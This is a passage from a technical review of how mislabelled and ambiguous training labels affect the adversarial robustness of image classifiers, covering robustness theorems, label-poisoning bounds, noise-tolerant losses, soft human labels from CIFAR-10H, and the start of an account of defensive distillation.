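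But the additions have a combined length of about σ√m, or 32σ. An attacker who moves the input by ε = 0.1 in their combined direction changes the prediction by 3.2σ, which adds about 10σ² to the squared error. This is a thousand times the error that the same noise adds without an attack. The nearest training examples are about 1.4 away, or 14 times as far as the attack moves the input.

The vulnerability that Hao and Zhang proved for ridgeless regression has the same cause. The adversarial error of a linear model with weights w is at least its ordinary error plus ε²‖w‖², and the noise makes ‖w‖² grow without limit. Without label noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights, so their norm cannot exceed that of the true weights and this kind of vulnerability disappears.

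Hao and Zhang proved that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, cannot give both accuracy and robustness when the useful information is spread over many directions of slowly declining variance. A penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial error down then makes the ordinary error many times larger than it would be with no penalty. If the information is concentrated in a few directions, a learner can achieve both by discarding the rest, but this requires knowing how many directions to keep.

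The vulnerability result also extends to two-layer networks in the neural tangent regime. These networks are so wide that training barely changes their weights, which makes the output close to a linear function of the weights. Gradient descent then finds a solution whose ordinary error vanishes but whose adversarial error grows without limit.

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, bounded the average steepness of such models, meaning the root-mean-square slope of the output as the input moves. He argued that the maximum slope can mislead, because a function may be very steep only in places that inputs almost never reach. For linear models, and for wide networks whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, the average slope is at least of order

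(Bayes error − training error) × √m,

where both errors are mean squared errors. A model that keeps fitting the noise thus becomes ten times steeper with a hundred times more data. For neural tangent networks with k hidden neurons, where k is proportional to the input dimension, √(m/k) replaces √m. A steep output is not proof of an adversarial example, since it may vary without crossing the threshold between classes, but a model with a gentle slope cannot change its answer over a short distance unless it was already close to that threshold.

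### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that any model must be steep if it fits noise and has too few parameters, however one trains it. They measured steepness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of distance between two inputs. Consider a family of models with p parameters, and labels with noise variance σ². With high probability, every model in the family whose mean squared training error is below σ² by an amount s satisfies

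L ≥ C · (s/σ) · √(md/p),

where C depends only weakly on the other quantities. In the linear example, p = d and s = σ², so the law gives a slope of order σ√m, which matches the length of the weights that fit the noise.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value at nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions. The proof is easiest to follow when each label is randomly +1 or −1.

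1. Fix one model with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, it cannot often output both +1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability that the model outputs it at a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. About half of the m examples carry that label. Ignoring constants, the probability that the model fits all of them is at most e^(−md/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p models that differ noticeably from one another. The probability that any of them fits the data is therefore at most e^(p − md/L²).
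4. This is negligible unless L is at least of order √(md/p).

A model with a gentle slope therefore needs about md parameters, although about m are enough to fit the labels. For inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, about md parameters are also sufficient, because a smooth bump of the right height can be placed at each training example, and describing these bumps takes m(d + 1) numbers.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so md is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which lowers the requirement to 1–10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The same reasoning gives 10–100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the networks being trained robustly in 2021 had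 at most about 1 billion.

They describe these comparisons as highly speculative. One difficulty is that the theorem requires σ² to be positive, but very few MNIST labels are wrong. They interpret σ² as the error of a reasonably good model, representing the difficult part of the task, but the theorem does not justify that reading.

The law also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition and obtains the weaker bound √(m/p), so for some data a number of parameters proportional to m may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related bound of order m^(1/d), which holds for any model size. For 60,000 examples, this is 1.01 in 784 dimensions and about 2 in 15 dimensions, so it barely constrains models of images.

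Having enough parameters makes a robust fit possible, but training may not find it. The wide networks Hao and Zhang studied have more than md parameters and still become fragile. A gentle slope alone also doesn't determine how well a model performs on new inputs under attack, a problem Bubeck and Sellke left open.

More and colleagues proved that if a model fits every training label exactly, its squared error under attack is at most L²ε² on the training data but at least σ² on new data, a gap of at least σ² − L²ε². However, the σ² comes from unpredictable noise in the new labels, and the gap remains even when ε is zero, so the result does not show how often an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

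### Is there a theorem for ordinary networks?

Paleka and Sanyal proposed such a theorem, as Conjecture 1, for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons and inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube. They conjecture that when the network fits all the labels, a sample of size polynomial in k and d, divided by η, is enough to guarantee a constant adversarial error. If true, this would replace the covering theorem's exponential sample size with a realistic one.

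The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. Dohmatob's result comes close, but it covers only linearised networks, bounds the slope instead of the adversarial error, and assumes that new labels are noisy too. Hao and Zhang's result does bound an adversarial error, but for regression, and only for the solution that gradient descent finds in the neural tangent regime.

The size of the polynomial matters a lot. A network with k hidden neurons has about kd weights and can fit roughly that many arbitrary labels. If a training set contains far more wrong labels than this, almost certainly no such network can fit them all, and the conjecture is vacuously true. At the other extreme, a network with at least one neuron per training example can fit noisy labels smoothly on a high-dimensional sphere by using one neuron for each example. The interesting cases lie between these extremes,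 where the number of training examples is larger than k but not much larger than kd/η.

### Vulnerability without label noise

Inductive bias can also make a network vulnerable even when every label is right. Theorem 2 of Sanyal and colleagues gives an example in the plane. One class occupies discs centred at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other discs centred at (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. With a radius just under 0.35, the two diagonal rows almost touch, but a straight line still fits between them.

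That line classifies every input correctly, but it passes within 0.01 of the discs. If ε = 0.1 and the line runs midway between the rows, about 8% of inputs are vulnerable. A different rule rounds both coordinates to whole numbers and checks whether their sum is even. Its boundary is a staircase that stays 0.5 away from the centre of every disc, so its adversarial error is zero for any ε up to about 0.15. The staircase comes from a family of rules with no greater capacity than the family of straight lines, though it looks more complicated. A learner biased towards straight boundaries will produce the vulnerable rule even with unlimited clean data.

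Sanyal and colleagues suspected that broad class labels lead networks to learn boundaries that are too simple, and tested this on CIFAR-100. The dataset groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, so maples and oaks, for instance, both count as trees. The team trained one ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 20 broad labels. They trained another on the 100 fine labels, then added up its scores within each broad class so that both networks predicted the same 20 classes. The network trained on fine labels had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tested.

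Label noise cannot explain this difference. A picture with a wrong broad label also has a wrong fine label, so the fine labels contain at least as many errors. More likely, distinguishing maples from oaks made the network learn features that also separate trees from other things more robustly. But the experiment tested only one architecture and one attack, PGD, and a stronger attack might reduce the difference.

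Theorems about training also show that it can produce vulnerable networks when robust ones exist, even without wrong labels. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, favours two-layer networks that are vulnerable even at the training examples, in cases where robust two-layer networks exist. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for data in clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. Gradient flow then finds networks that classify new inputs well but fail under small L2 perturbations, although robust networks could fit the same data.

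*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) shows that, even in linear models with clean labels, ridgeless solutions can have a higher adversarial error than regularised ones. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's noise-free result, which shows only that the norm of the fitted weights is at most that of the true weights. Weights with a smaller norm may still do better under attack.

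A high adversarial error after training on noisy labels is therefore not evidence that the noise caused it. Measuring the effect of the noise requires training the same network on the same images with and without the wrong labels, then comparing the adversarial errors.

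## How much harm mislabelled data does, and which errors matter

### Networks trained on randomly flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues made this comparison on toy-MNIST, a problem built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each example is a copy of one of these images with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to every pixel. They generated 4,000 training examples, flipped the labels of a fraction η, and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They attacked it with 400 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the range from black to white.

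The outcome depended on the pixel noise. When σ² was small, all copies of a digit were nearly identical, so the network could not separate the mislabelled copies from the rest. It did not fit the wrong labels, and its test and adversarial errors stayed low. When σ² was larger, the network used each copy's distinctive pixel noise to memorise the wrong labels. Its training error fell to zero, its test error rose with η, and its adversarial error rose even more. At σ² = 1, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of noise rates while the adversarial error climbed steeply.

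Wrong labels therefore did serious harm only when the network fitted them, as we would expect from the covering theorems. But those theorems cannot explain the harm at σ² = 1, where two copies of the same digit typically differ by about 1.4 at each pixel. The attacker can change a pixel by only 0.25, so a mislabelled training example is almost never within reach. The explanation for ridgeless regression is more likely to apply here, with the pixel noise as the uninformative part of each input.

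Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result on the full MNIST dataset. They gave a random class to a fraction η of the training images. One in ten of these images keeps its correct label by chance, so η = 20% means that 18% of all training labels are wrong. They then trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for 60 passes through the data. As η increased, the adversarial error under a 20-step PGD attack rose sharply, while the test error grew much more slowly. Repeated runs gave almost identical curves.

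The CIFAR-10 network was a DenseNet-121, a much deeper model, and its results are the ones Paleka and Sanyal compared with the covering theorem. The budget of 0.004 that produced an adversarial error of about 80% at 10% noise is only about 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Standard networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels already fail on nearly every image at the common budget of 8/255, so label noise can make a visible difference only at much smaller budgets, where it makes an already vulnerable network easier to fool.

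Label noise can also lower test accuracy. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet-18 fitted almost all its CIFAR-10 training labels at every noise rate, but its accuracy on clean test images fell as the rate rose. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Its test accuracy was 88.9% with clean labels, 80.2% with 10% of them wrong and 62% with half of them wrong. Adversarial error includes ordinary error, so on harder datasets part of its increase under label noise comes from lower ordinary accuracy.

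### Early stopping

By iteration 20, the toy-MNIST network classified the correctly labelled training examples well but had not yet fitted the mislabelled ones, and by iteration 160 it had fitted them all. Attacks succeeded much less often at iteration 20 than at iteration 160.

Sanyal and colleagues projected the activations of the network's last hidden layer onto the two directions in which they varied most, and found that most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples. For instance, 0s altered so that the network classified them as 1s lay next to training 0s mislabelled as 1.

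This plot is good evidence that attacks exploit the features the network used to memorise wrong labels. It is weaker evidence that an attack moves an image towards a particular mislabelled image, because two inputs can have similar activations and still be far apart as images. The final layer also separates the classes with a flat boundary in this activation space, so every input classified as 1 must lie on the same side of it.

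Other networks show the same order of learning. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes how a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial data with flipped labels first learns the pattern that predicts the class, then memorises the noise in individual examples. VGG networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved similarly.

Stopping early only partly helps, since some attacks still succeeded at iteration 20. Toy-MNIST is also an unusually easy case, because all the correctly labelled examples of a digit look alike and the network learns them together. Real datasets contain rare images with correct labels, which networks also tend to fit late, so stopping before the network fits the wrong labels can leave these rare images unlearned.

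It can also be hard to know when to stop training. The usual rule, to stop when accuracy on held-out images no longer improves, can let a network memorise all the label noise. In the experiment with cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, large networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label. A better guide would be the error under attack on held-out images with reliable labels.

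### Random errors and chosen errors

One might expect an attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel to do far more damage than random flips. Theorem 5 of Paleka and Sanyal limits the difference. Suppose that a poisoner can place N = ηm mislabelled examples anywhere among the possible inputs, in a training set of m examples. Let V be the largest share of inputs that the poisoner can put within ε of a wrong label. Now compare this with T randomly drawn examples whose labels flip independently with probability η. If

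T ≥ (2N/(ηV)) · ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the random flips put at least V/2 of the inputs within 2ε of a wrong label.

The proof reuses the covering argument, with a ball of radius ε around each of the poisoner's N examples. Together, these balls contain a share V of the inputs, and after the least probable balls are discarded, the rest still contain at least V/2. With T examples, random flips put a wrong label in every remaining ball. The attacker needs twice the budget because two points in the same ball can be 2ε apart.

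The logarithm appears because random flips keep landing in balls that already contain a wrong label. Similarly, completing a set of collectable cards takes many more purchases than there are cards, because buyers keep getting duplicates.

Paleka and Sanyal's theorem requires many more wrong labels from uniform noise than from poisoning and guarantees a smaller effect, although they conclude that uniform noise is almost as harmful as the worst poisoning. Suppose that a poisoner exposes 80% of inputs by mislabelling 100 of 10,000 examples. With δ = 5%, the theorem guarantees that uniform noise exposes half as many inputs, 40%, but it requires about 190,000 examples with about 1,900 wrong labels, 19 times as many as the poisoner used.

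Doubling the budget may be an even bigger concession. If images vary in k independent ways, doubling it has about the same effect as multiplying the number of wrong labels by 2^k, or roughly a thousand when k = 10. The theorem also counts only inputs near a mislabelled example, so it leaves out the extra damage from a network's inductive bias.

Sanyal and colleagues warn that label poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training labels, could make a model easy to attack without lowering its test accuracy. Theorem 5 shows that, with enough data, this damage does not require a clever choice of examples, so accidental errors deserve attention too.

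### Errors in rare subgroups

Some label errors do much less harm than uniformly random ones. Proposition 6 of Paleka and Sanyal gives an example with inputs in separate intervals of a number line, each of length 1/2. Half of all inputs fall in A common intervals and the other half in B rare ones, where B is much larger than A. The true class is 0 everywhere. Under uniform noise, every label flips with probability η. Under the less harmful noise, only labels in the rare intervals flip, with probability 2η, so the expected number of wrong labels is the same.

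With 10 common intervals, 10,000 rare ones, 10,000 training examples, η = 5% and ε = 0.05, each kind of noise produces about 500 wrong labels.

- **Uniform noise** puts about 250 wrong labels in the common intervals, or 25 in each. A wrong label exposes everything within 0.05 on either side, up to a fifth of its interval, so 25 of them expose nearly all of it. Every interpolating classifier is therefore vulnerable on about half of all inputs.
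- **Noise in the rare intervals** spreads all 500 wrong labels over 10,000 intervals. Each exposes at most a fifth of an interval that contains only 0.005% of inputs. A classifier that is right everywhere except at the mislabelled examples is vulnerable on at most 0.5% of inputs.

The same number of errors can thus expose a hundredth as many inputs. Paleka and Sanyal prove more generally that when the sample size is proportional to A, up to logarithmic factors, uniform noise forces a constant adversarial error. When the noise is in the rare intervals, some interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of order A/B.

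Uniform noise harms every interpolating classifier, but when the errors are rare and scattered, the proposition shows only that a robust interpolating classifier exists. A real network might fit those errors in a way that leaves many more inputs vulnerable to attack, as happened with the T-shaped regions.

### Human errors

Human mistakes may resemble the second kind of noise, because people are more likely to mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal tested this with CIFAR labels that Wei and colleagues collected from online workers. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels (after a majority vote) and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks until they fitted every one of these labels. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-34s on the original labels and on labels with uniform noise at the same rates, then attacked all the networks with PGD.

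On both datasets, human errors raised adversarial error less than uniform errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, even though about one in eleven of its training labels was wrong.

Paleka and Sanyal also compared memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an image when that image is left out of training. A high score indicates an unusual image, because the model can't learn to classify it from the rest of the data. In CIFAR-10, the images that workers mislabelled had higher average scores than other images of the same class. This fits the idea that people make most of their labelling errors in rare subgroups.

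Other explanations are possible, however. Workers often confuse similar classes, whereas uniform noise treats all wrong classes alike. A truck labelled "automobile" may already lie near the boundary between these classes, where other images are vulnerable anyway. Paleka and Sanyal did not include a control with artificial noise that matched the workers' rate of confusion for each pair of classes but was applied to randomly chosen images. If such noise did as little harm as the human errors, the difference would be explained by which classes the workers confused, but if it did much more harm, the explanation would be which images they mislabelled.

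Experiments with injected noise show that fitting wrong labels can make a network easier to attack. Given this result, though, 10% uniform noise probably exaggerates the effect of 10% human error. This makes it less plausible that the errors already in CIFAR-10 explain much of the vulnerability of networks trained on it. Probably fewer than 1% of its training labels are wrong, and adding several times as many human errors barely changed the outcome.

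This may not hold for every source of labels. A data pipeline fault that shuffles some labels would produce nearly uniform noise, and errors in labels scraped from web pages could fall anywhere in between. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and an audit would be more useful if it also recorded whether the errors fall on typical or unusual images.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

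A developer can change the loss instead of stopping early, so that labels with a low predicted probability have less influence on training. Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's label. The usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, has a slope of size 1/p, so the labels with the lowest p have the most influence. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu introduced in 2018, uses (1 − p^q)/q instead. This multiplies the slope by p^q. With q = 0.7, the slope keeps 93% of its size at p = 0.9, but only 4% at p = 0.01.

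Such losses can preserve much of the test accuracy. In Jana and Ghosh's experiment on Fashion-MNIST with half the labels wrong, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 raised the accuracy from 62% to 83.4%. Their own family of losses, which has two adjustable parameters, reached 84.4% at the best setting. However, these losses also reduce the influence of correct but difficult examples. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 lowered the accuracy from 67.8% to 55.9%, though Jana and Ghosh's losses reduced it much less at most settings.

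There is little evidence that these noise-tolerant losses help against attacks. Jana and Ghosh trained and tested networks on adversarial MNIST images. On images made with PGD, accuracy was 99.5% with cross-entropy, 99.1% with generalised cross-entropy and 99.6% with the best version of their own loss. But they computed the attacks on a separate, smaller network, so the images did not target the weaknesses of the networks under test. They also left all the training labels unchanged, so the experiment does not show whether a noise-tolerant loss reduces the harm from wrong labels.

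Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, combined wrong labels with attacks. They trained on two versions of the CIFAR-10 labels given by human workers, three per image. One version uses the majority vote (about 9% wrong), and the other uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one (about 40% wrong). Their baseline was a variational information bottleneck, a network that adds randomness to its internal features and limits how much information they keep about the input. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with and without an attack at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255).

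| Training method | 9% wrong, no attack | 9% wrong, attack | 40% wrong, no attack | 40% wrong, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, cross-entropy | 86.1 | 52.3 | 73.8 | 43.3 |
| Baseline, generalised cross-entropy | 85.7 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 43.3 |
| Labels cleaned with ELR+, then baseline | 92.7 | 39.9 | 86.7 | 42.7 |
| Labels cleaned with ProMix, then baseline | 92.4 | 51.3 | 91.2 | 52.9 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 94.2 | 69.4 | 88.0 | 64.4 |

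Generalised cross-entropy raised ordinary accuracy by five points at the higher noise rate but did not improve accuracy under attack, and at larger attack budgets it did worse than cross-entropy. The baseline results also fit the finding that human errors are comparatively mild. Raising the share of wrong labels from 9% to 40% lowered accuracy by 12 points without an attack and by 9 points with one, so the attack did not increase the damage from wrong labels.

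Huang and colleagues' own method did best under the single-step attack. It trains two encoders, one for features associated with clean labels and one for features associated with noise, and pushes them to learn different things. However, single-step attacks are weak, and random internal features can make their gradients less reliable. PGD or AutoAttack would probably find many more successful adversarial examples, and might change the ranking of the methods.

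*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a method that targets memorisation more directly. The network gets an extra output trained to predict random labels for the training images. Success at this task is a sign of memorisation, so the method penalises it. On ImageNet, the penalty improved a vision transformer's accuracy under every attack tested, though accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 was still only 18%. The penalty discourages memorising correct labels as well as wrong ones, so the improvement does not measure the harm from label errors in ImageNet.

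### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Label noise may also change which features of an image a network uses. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a small perturbation can mask fine detail more easily than coarse shapes. A network that relies on fine detail should therefore be easier to fool.

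Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) measured this reliance in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*. They divided the frequencies into eight bands, filtered images to keep each of the 256 possible combinations, and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label each time. A band's importance is its average contribution when added to combinations of the others (its Shapley value). Among networks trained on ImageNet, those that relied more on low frequencies tended to be more robust to attacks.

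Luo and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20% and 100% of the images in Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and trained three kinds of network on each version. As the noise increased, all three relied less on low frequencies and spread their reliance more evenly across the frequency bands. They conclude that label noise makes networks use more non-robust features, and suggest that this is one reason it harms robustness.

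Networks trained on noisy labels may rely more evenly on all frequency bands simply because they have learned less. Luo and colleagues found that untrained networks also rely on all bands about equally, and a network cannot learn anything about the classes when every label is random. They did not attack the networks trained on noisy labels, so it is unclear whether the shift went with greater vulnerability. They also point out that attacks on low frequencies can succeed, so a preference for coarse shapes does not guarantee robustness.

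### What cleaning the labels achieves

Cleaning the labels can improve a network by at most the difference between training it on noisy labels and training it on clean ones. That difference is large in the MNIST experiments with heavy uniform noise, but close to zero for human errors on CIFAR-10.

Automatic cleaning achieves less than this. In Huang and colleagues' table, both cleaning methods, ELR+ and ProMix, raised ordinary accuracy by at least six points. Under attack, ELR+ lowered accuracy at both noise rates, while ProMix helped only at the higher rate, and at a larger attack budget of ε = 0.2 it did worse than no cleaning. The comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues also attacked the cleaning model and trained the final network on its output. The results therefore do not show that correct labels make a network less robust.

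Cleaning can also remove useful examples. Sanyal and colleagues note that an image from a very rare subgroup can look just like a labelling error, because the training set has no similar images with the same label. A filter that discards images with labels to which the model assigns low probability will discard some of these, and the model may then fail on similar images in use.

Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, because the network is still biased towards simple boundaries. They saw this bias in three networks of different widths and depths, trained on correctly labelled clusters of points in the plane. The networks' boundaries ran close to some clusters, while the nearest-neighbour rule's boundary did not run close to any.

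Some labels have no correct replacement. For some ImageNet errors, for example, the workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study could not agree on a single better class.

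## Ambiguous examples trained with a single hard label

Suppose 60% of people call a blurred picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Data cleaning cannot find the correct label, because the picture does not contain enough information to determine it. If the training set allows only one class per picture, "cat" is the better choice, but a target of 100% cat is still too certain. Hard labels on such pictures can distort a decision boundary even if no annotator makes a careless mistake.

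### Prediction minus target

A network computes a score z_k for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, q_k = e^(z_k)/Σ e^(z_j). If the target gives class k the probability t_k, the cross-entropy loss is −Σ t_k ln q_k. Since the target probabilities add up to one, this equals ln Σ e^(z_j) − Σ t_k z_k, and its derivative with respect to z_k is

q_k − t_k.

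The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the target. Training raises a class's logit when its predicted probability is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above the target.

With only two classes, the predicted probability of "cat" depends on the logit gap g = z_cat − z_dog and is q_cat = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). When the gap is zero, the network gives "cat" 50%. If the soft label is 60% cat and 40% dog, the gradient on the cat logit is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training widens the gap. The gradient reaches zero at g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the gap overshoots to 5, the network gives "cat" 99.3% and the gradient is +0.39, so training narrows the gap.

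With the hard label "cat", the gradient is −0.5 at a gap of zero, −0.4 at 0.41 and −0.007 at 5. The gradient never reaches zero, because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%. If training could adjust the gap directly, each tenfold increase in the number of steps would widen it by about 2.3.

A large logit gap does not by itself make a picture easier or harder to attack. The picture's distance to the boundary is roughly the gap divided by the rate at which the gap changes as the picture changes. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the network much more confident, but it also multiplies both of these quantities by ten, so the boundary stays where it was. Hard labels bend the boundary only if similar pictures have conflicting labels.

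### Ten near-identical pictures

Imagine ten nearly identical versions of the blurred picture, with a different person labelling each one. Six people answer "cat" and four answer "dog".

A model with too little capacity to tell the ten pictures apart gives them all the same prediction. The average gradient on the cat logit is then q_cat − 0.6, the same as with the soft label. The model learns to give "cat" a probability of 60%. It then predicts "cat" for all ten pictures and does not fit the other four labels.

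An interpolating model fits all ten labels, so its boundary must separate the six pictures with one label from the four with the other. Suppose a picture labelled "cat" lies 0.1 away from one labelled "dog", and the model gives each picture's label a probability of 99%. The logit gap falls from 4.6 to −4.6 over that distance, an average slope of 92 per unit, and the boundary passes within 0.05 of at least one of the two pictures. More training makes the slope steeper. If all ten pictures had the 60/40 soft label, a constant logit gap of 0.41 would fit them perfectly, with no boundary between them.

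If a model fits the label "dog" on an ambiguous picture, every cat picture within ε of it becomes vulnerable to adversarial perturbation, as with label noise in the covering theorems. If ε is large enough, this includes clear pictures of cats.

Soft labels would not make the ten pictures safe. Even with a slope of only 8 per unit, a gap of 0.41 would put the boundary about 0.05 away. Any accurate classifier whose probabilities vary smoothly has a boundary close to inputs with nearly balanced class probabilities. Soft labels can remove only the extra bends that come from fitting conflicting labels.

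Majority voting also removes many of these bends. If annotators split 60/40 on a picture and "dog" is the minority label, a single annotator answers "dog" 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of 51 only about 7% of the time. Hard labels based on many votes therefore seldom conflict, except on pictures where opinion is almost evenly divided, but they still push the network's predictions towards certainty.

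Hard labels may also require a larger network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) compares how many neurons are enough to guarantee a given classification error with soft and hard labels. When the margin γ between the classes is smaller than that error, soft-label training reduces the number by a factor of γ. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a smaller network might succeed with either kind of label.

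### Human labels for CIFAR-10

To train on real ambiguity, researchers need many independent answers for each image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected them for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to create CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 online workers, who each classified 200 images, 20 from every class, by clicking one of ten labels as quickly and accurately as possible. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the team excluded 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. The dataset has 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. Most of the disagreement is in about 30% of the images.

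In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used CIFAR-10H to separate the effect of using hard labels from the effect of keeping the same label throughout training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 8,000 of the images for 200 passes through the data. In one version, each image received a new hard label at the start of every pass, drawn at random from its human answers. A single hard label y gives the gradient q − e_y, where q is the model's predicted distribution and e_y is the one-hot target. Averaged over the draws, the gradient is q − p, where p is the distribution of human answers. This is the same gradient the soft label gives. The draws add random variation only on images where people disagree.

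The networks trained on fresh hard labels performed almost exactly like those trained on soft labels, with losses of 0.505 and 0.510 against the human answers for unseen images. With fixed majority labels, the loss was 0.728. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each randomly drawn label for 5, 10 or 50 passes before replacing it, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. Hard labels are thus harmless on average if they keep changing in the right proportions, but they do damage when one stays fixed long enough for the network to fit it.

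Accuracy changed much less than the loss, from 85.7% with majority labels to 86.9% with soft labels, so most of the improvement came from better probabilities rather than different predictions. These figures are for unperturbed images, so they do not measure how far each image is from the decision boundary.

Hard labels can reduce accuracy more when more of the images are ambiguous. Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, generated 15,000 pictures of coloured circles and ellipses, 60% of which blended the colours or shapes of different classes. They knew the exact proportions of each blend, so the soft labels had no errors. Networks trained on only the most probable class averaged 82.5% accuracy over three random splits of the data, compared with 91.0% for networks trained on the full proportions. On microscope images of mouse bone with about 15 human answers each, the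 averages were 62.2% and 69.0%, but results varied so much between splits that this difference is less certain. Grossmann and colleagues did not test any of the networks against adversarial attacks.

### Attacks on networks trained with human labels

Peterson and colleagues first trained eight network designs on the usual 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with hard labels. They then continued training each one on CIFAR-10H, using either the human soft labels or, as a control, the original hard labels for the same images. They divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images into ten parts and repeated this second stage ten times, holding out a different part each time.

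The table shows the results of the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, with an L∞ budget of 4 on the 0–255 colour scale. Accuracy is the percentage of attacked images that the network classified correctly. Loss is the cross-entropy against the original hard label.

| Network | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human labels | Change in accuracy (points) | Loss, hard labels | Loss, human labels |
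|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Human labels improved accuracy in five of the eight designs, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 24.5%. Under PGD, a multi-step attack, accuracy fell to 0% for every network trained on hard labels and to about 1% for every one trained on human labels. An ordinary attack therefore still found an adversarial example within the budget for almost every image.

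The loss under attack fell by about half, and Peterson and colleagues gave this result more weight. They also found that the loss rose more slowly over successive PGD steps and soon levelled off, and concluded that networks trained on human labels take much more effort to attack. But a lower loss can simply mean that the network is less confident in its wrong answers. A useless network that ignored the image and gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, which is lower than the loss of six of the eight networks trained on human labels.

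The two-Gaussian example from the introduction shows the difference between loss and vulnerability. A classifier with a logit gap of 2x in favour of class B gives the correct probabilities. A second classifier with a gap of 20x has the same boundary, at zero, but is far too confident. If an attacker moves a member of B from 0.2 to −0.3, both classifiers switch from B to A. The loss is then 1.04 for the well-calibrated classifier and 6.0 for the overconfident one, although the same inputs are vulnerable in both.

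The experiment shows that training on human labels makes networks less confident when an attack succeeds, and can make a weak attack succeed less often. It does not show that this training moves the boundary far enough from the examples to stop a strong attack.

The experiment is also an incomplete test of the harm from hard labels, because every network had already trained on 50,000 of them before the second stage, which used at most 9,000 images with human labels. Bends in the decision boundaries from the first stage may have survived the second. Peterson and colleagues also trained networks entirely on human labels. These were slightly more accurate on ordinary images than hard-label controls, but they did not report attacks on these networks.

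### Defensive distillation

Soft labels had already failed once as a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called defensive distillation, in which the soft labels come from a network instead of from people. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 20, which spreads the probabilities over more classes.
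2. Use that network's output probabilities as soft labels for a second network, and train it at the same temperature.
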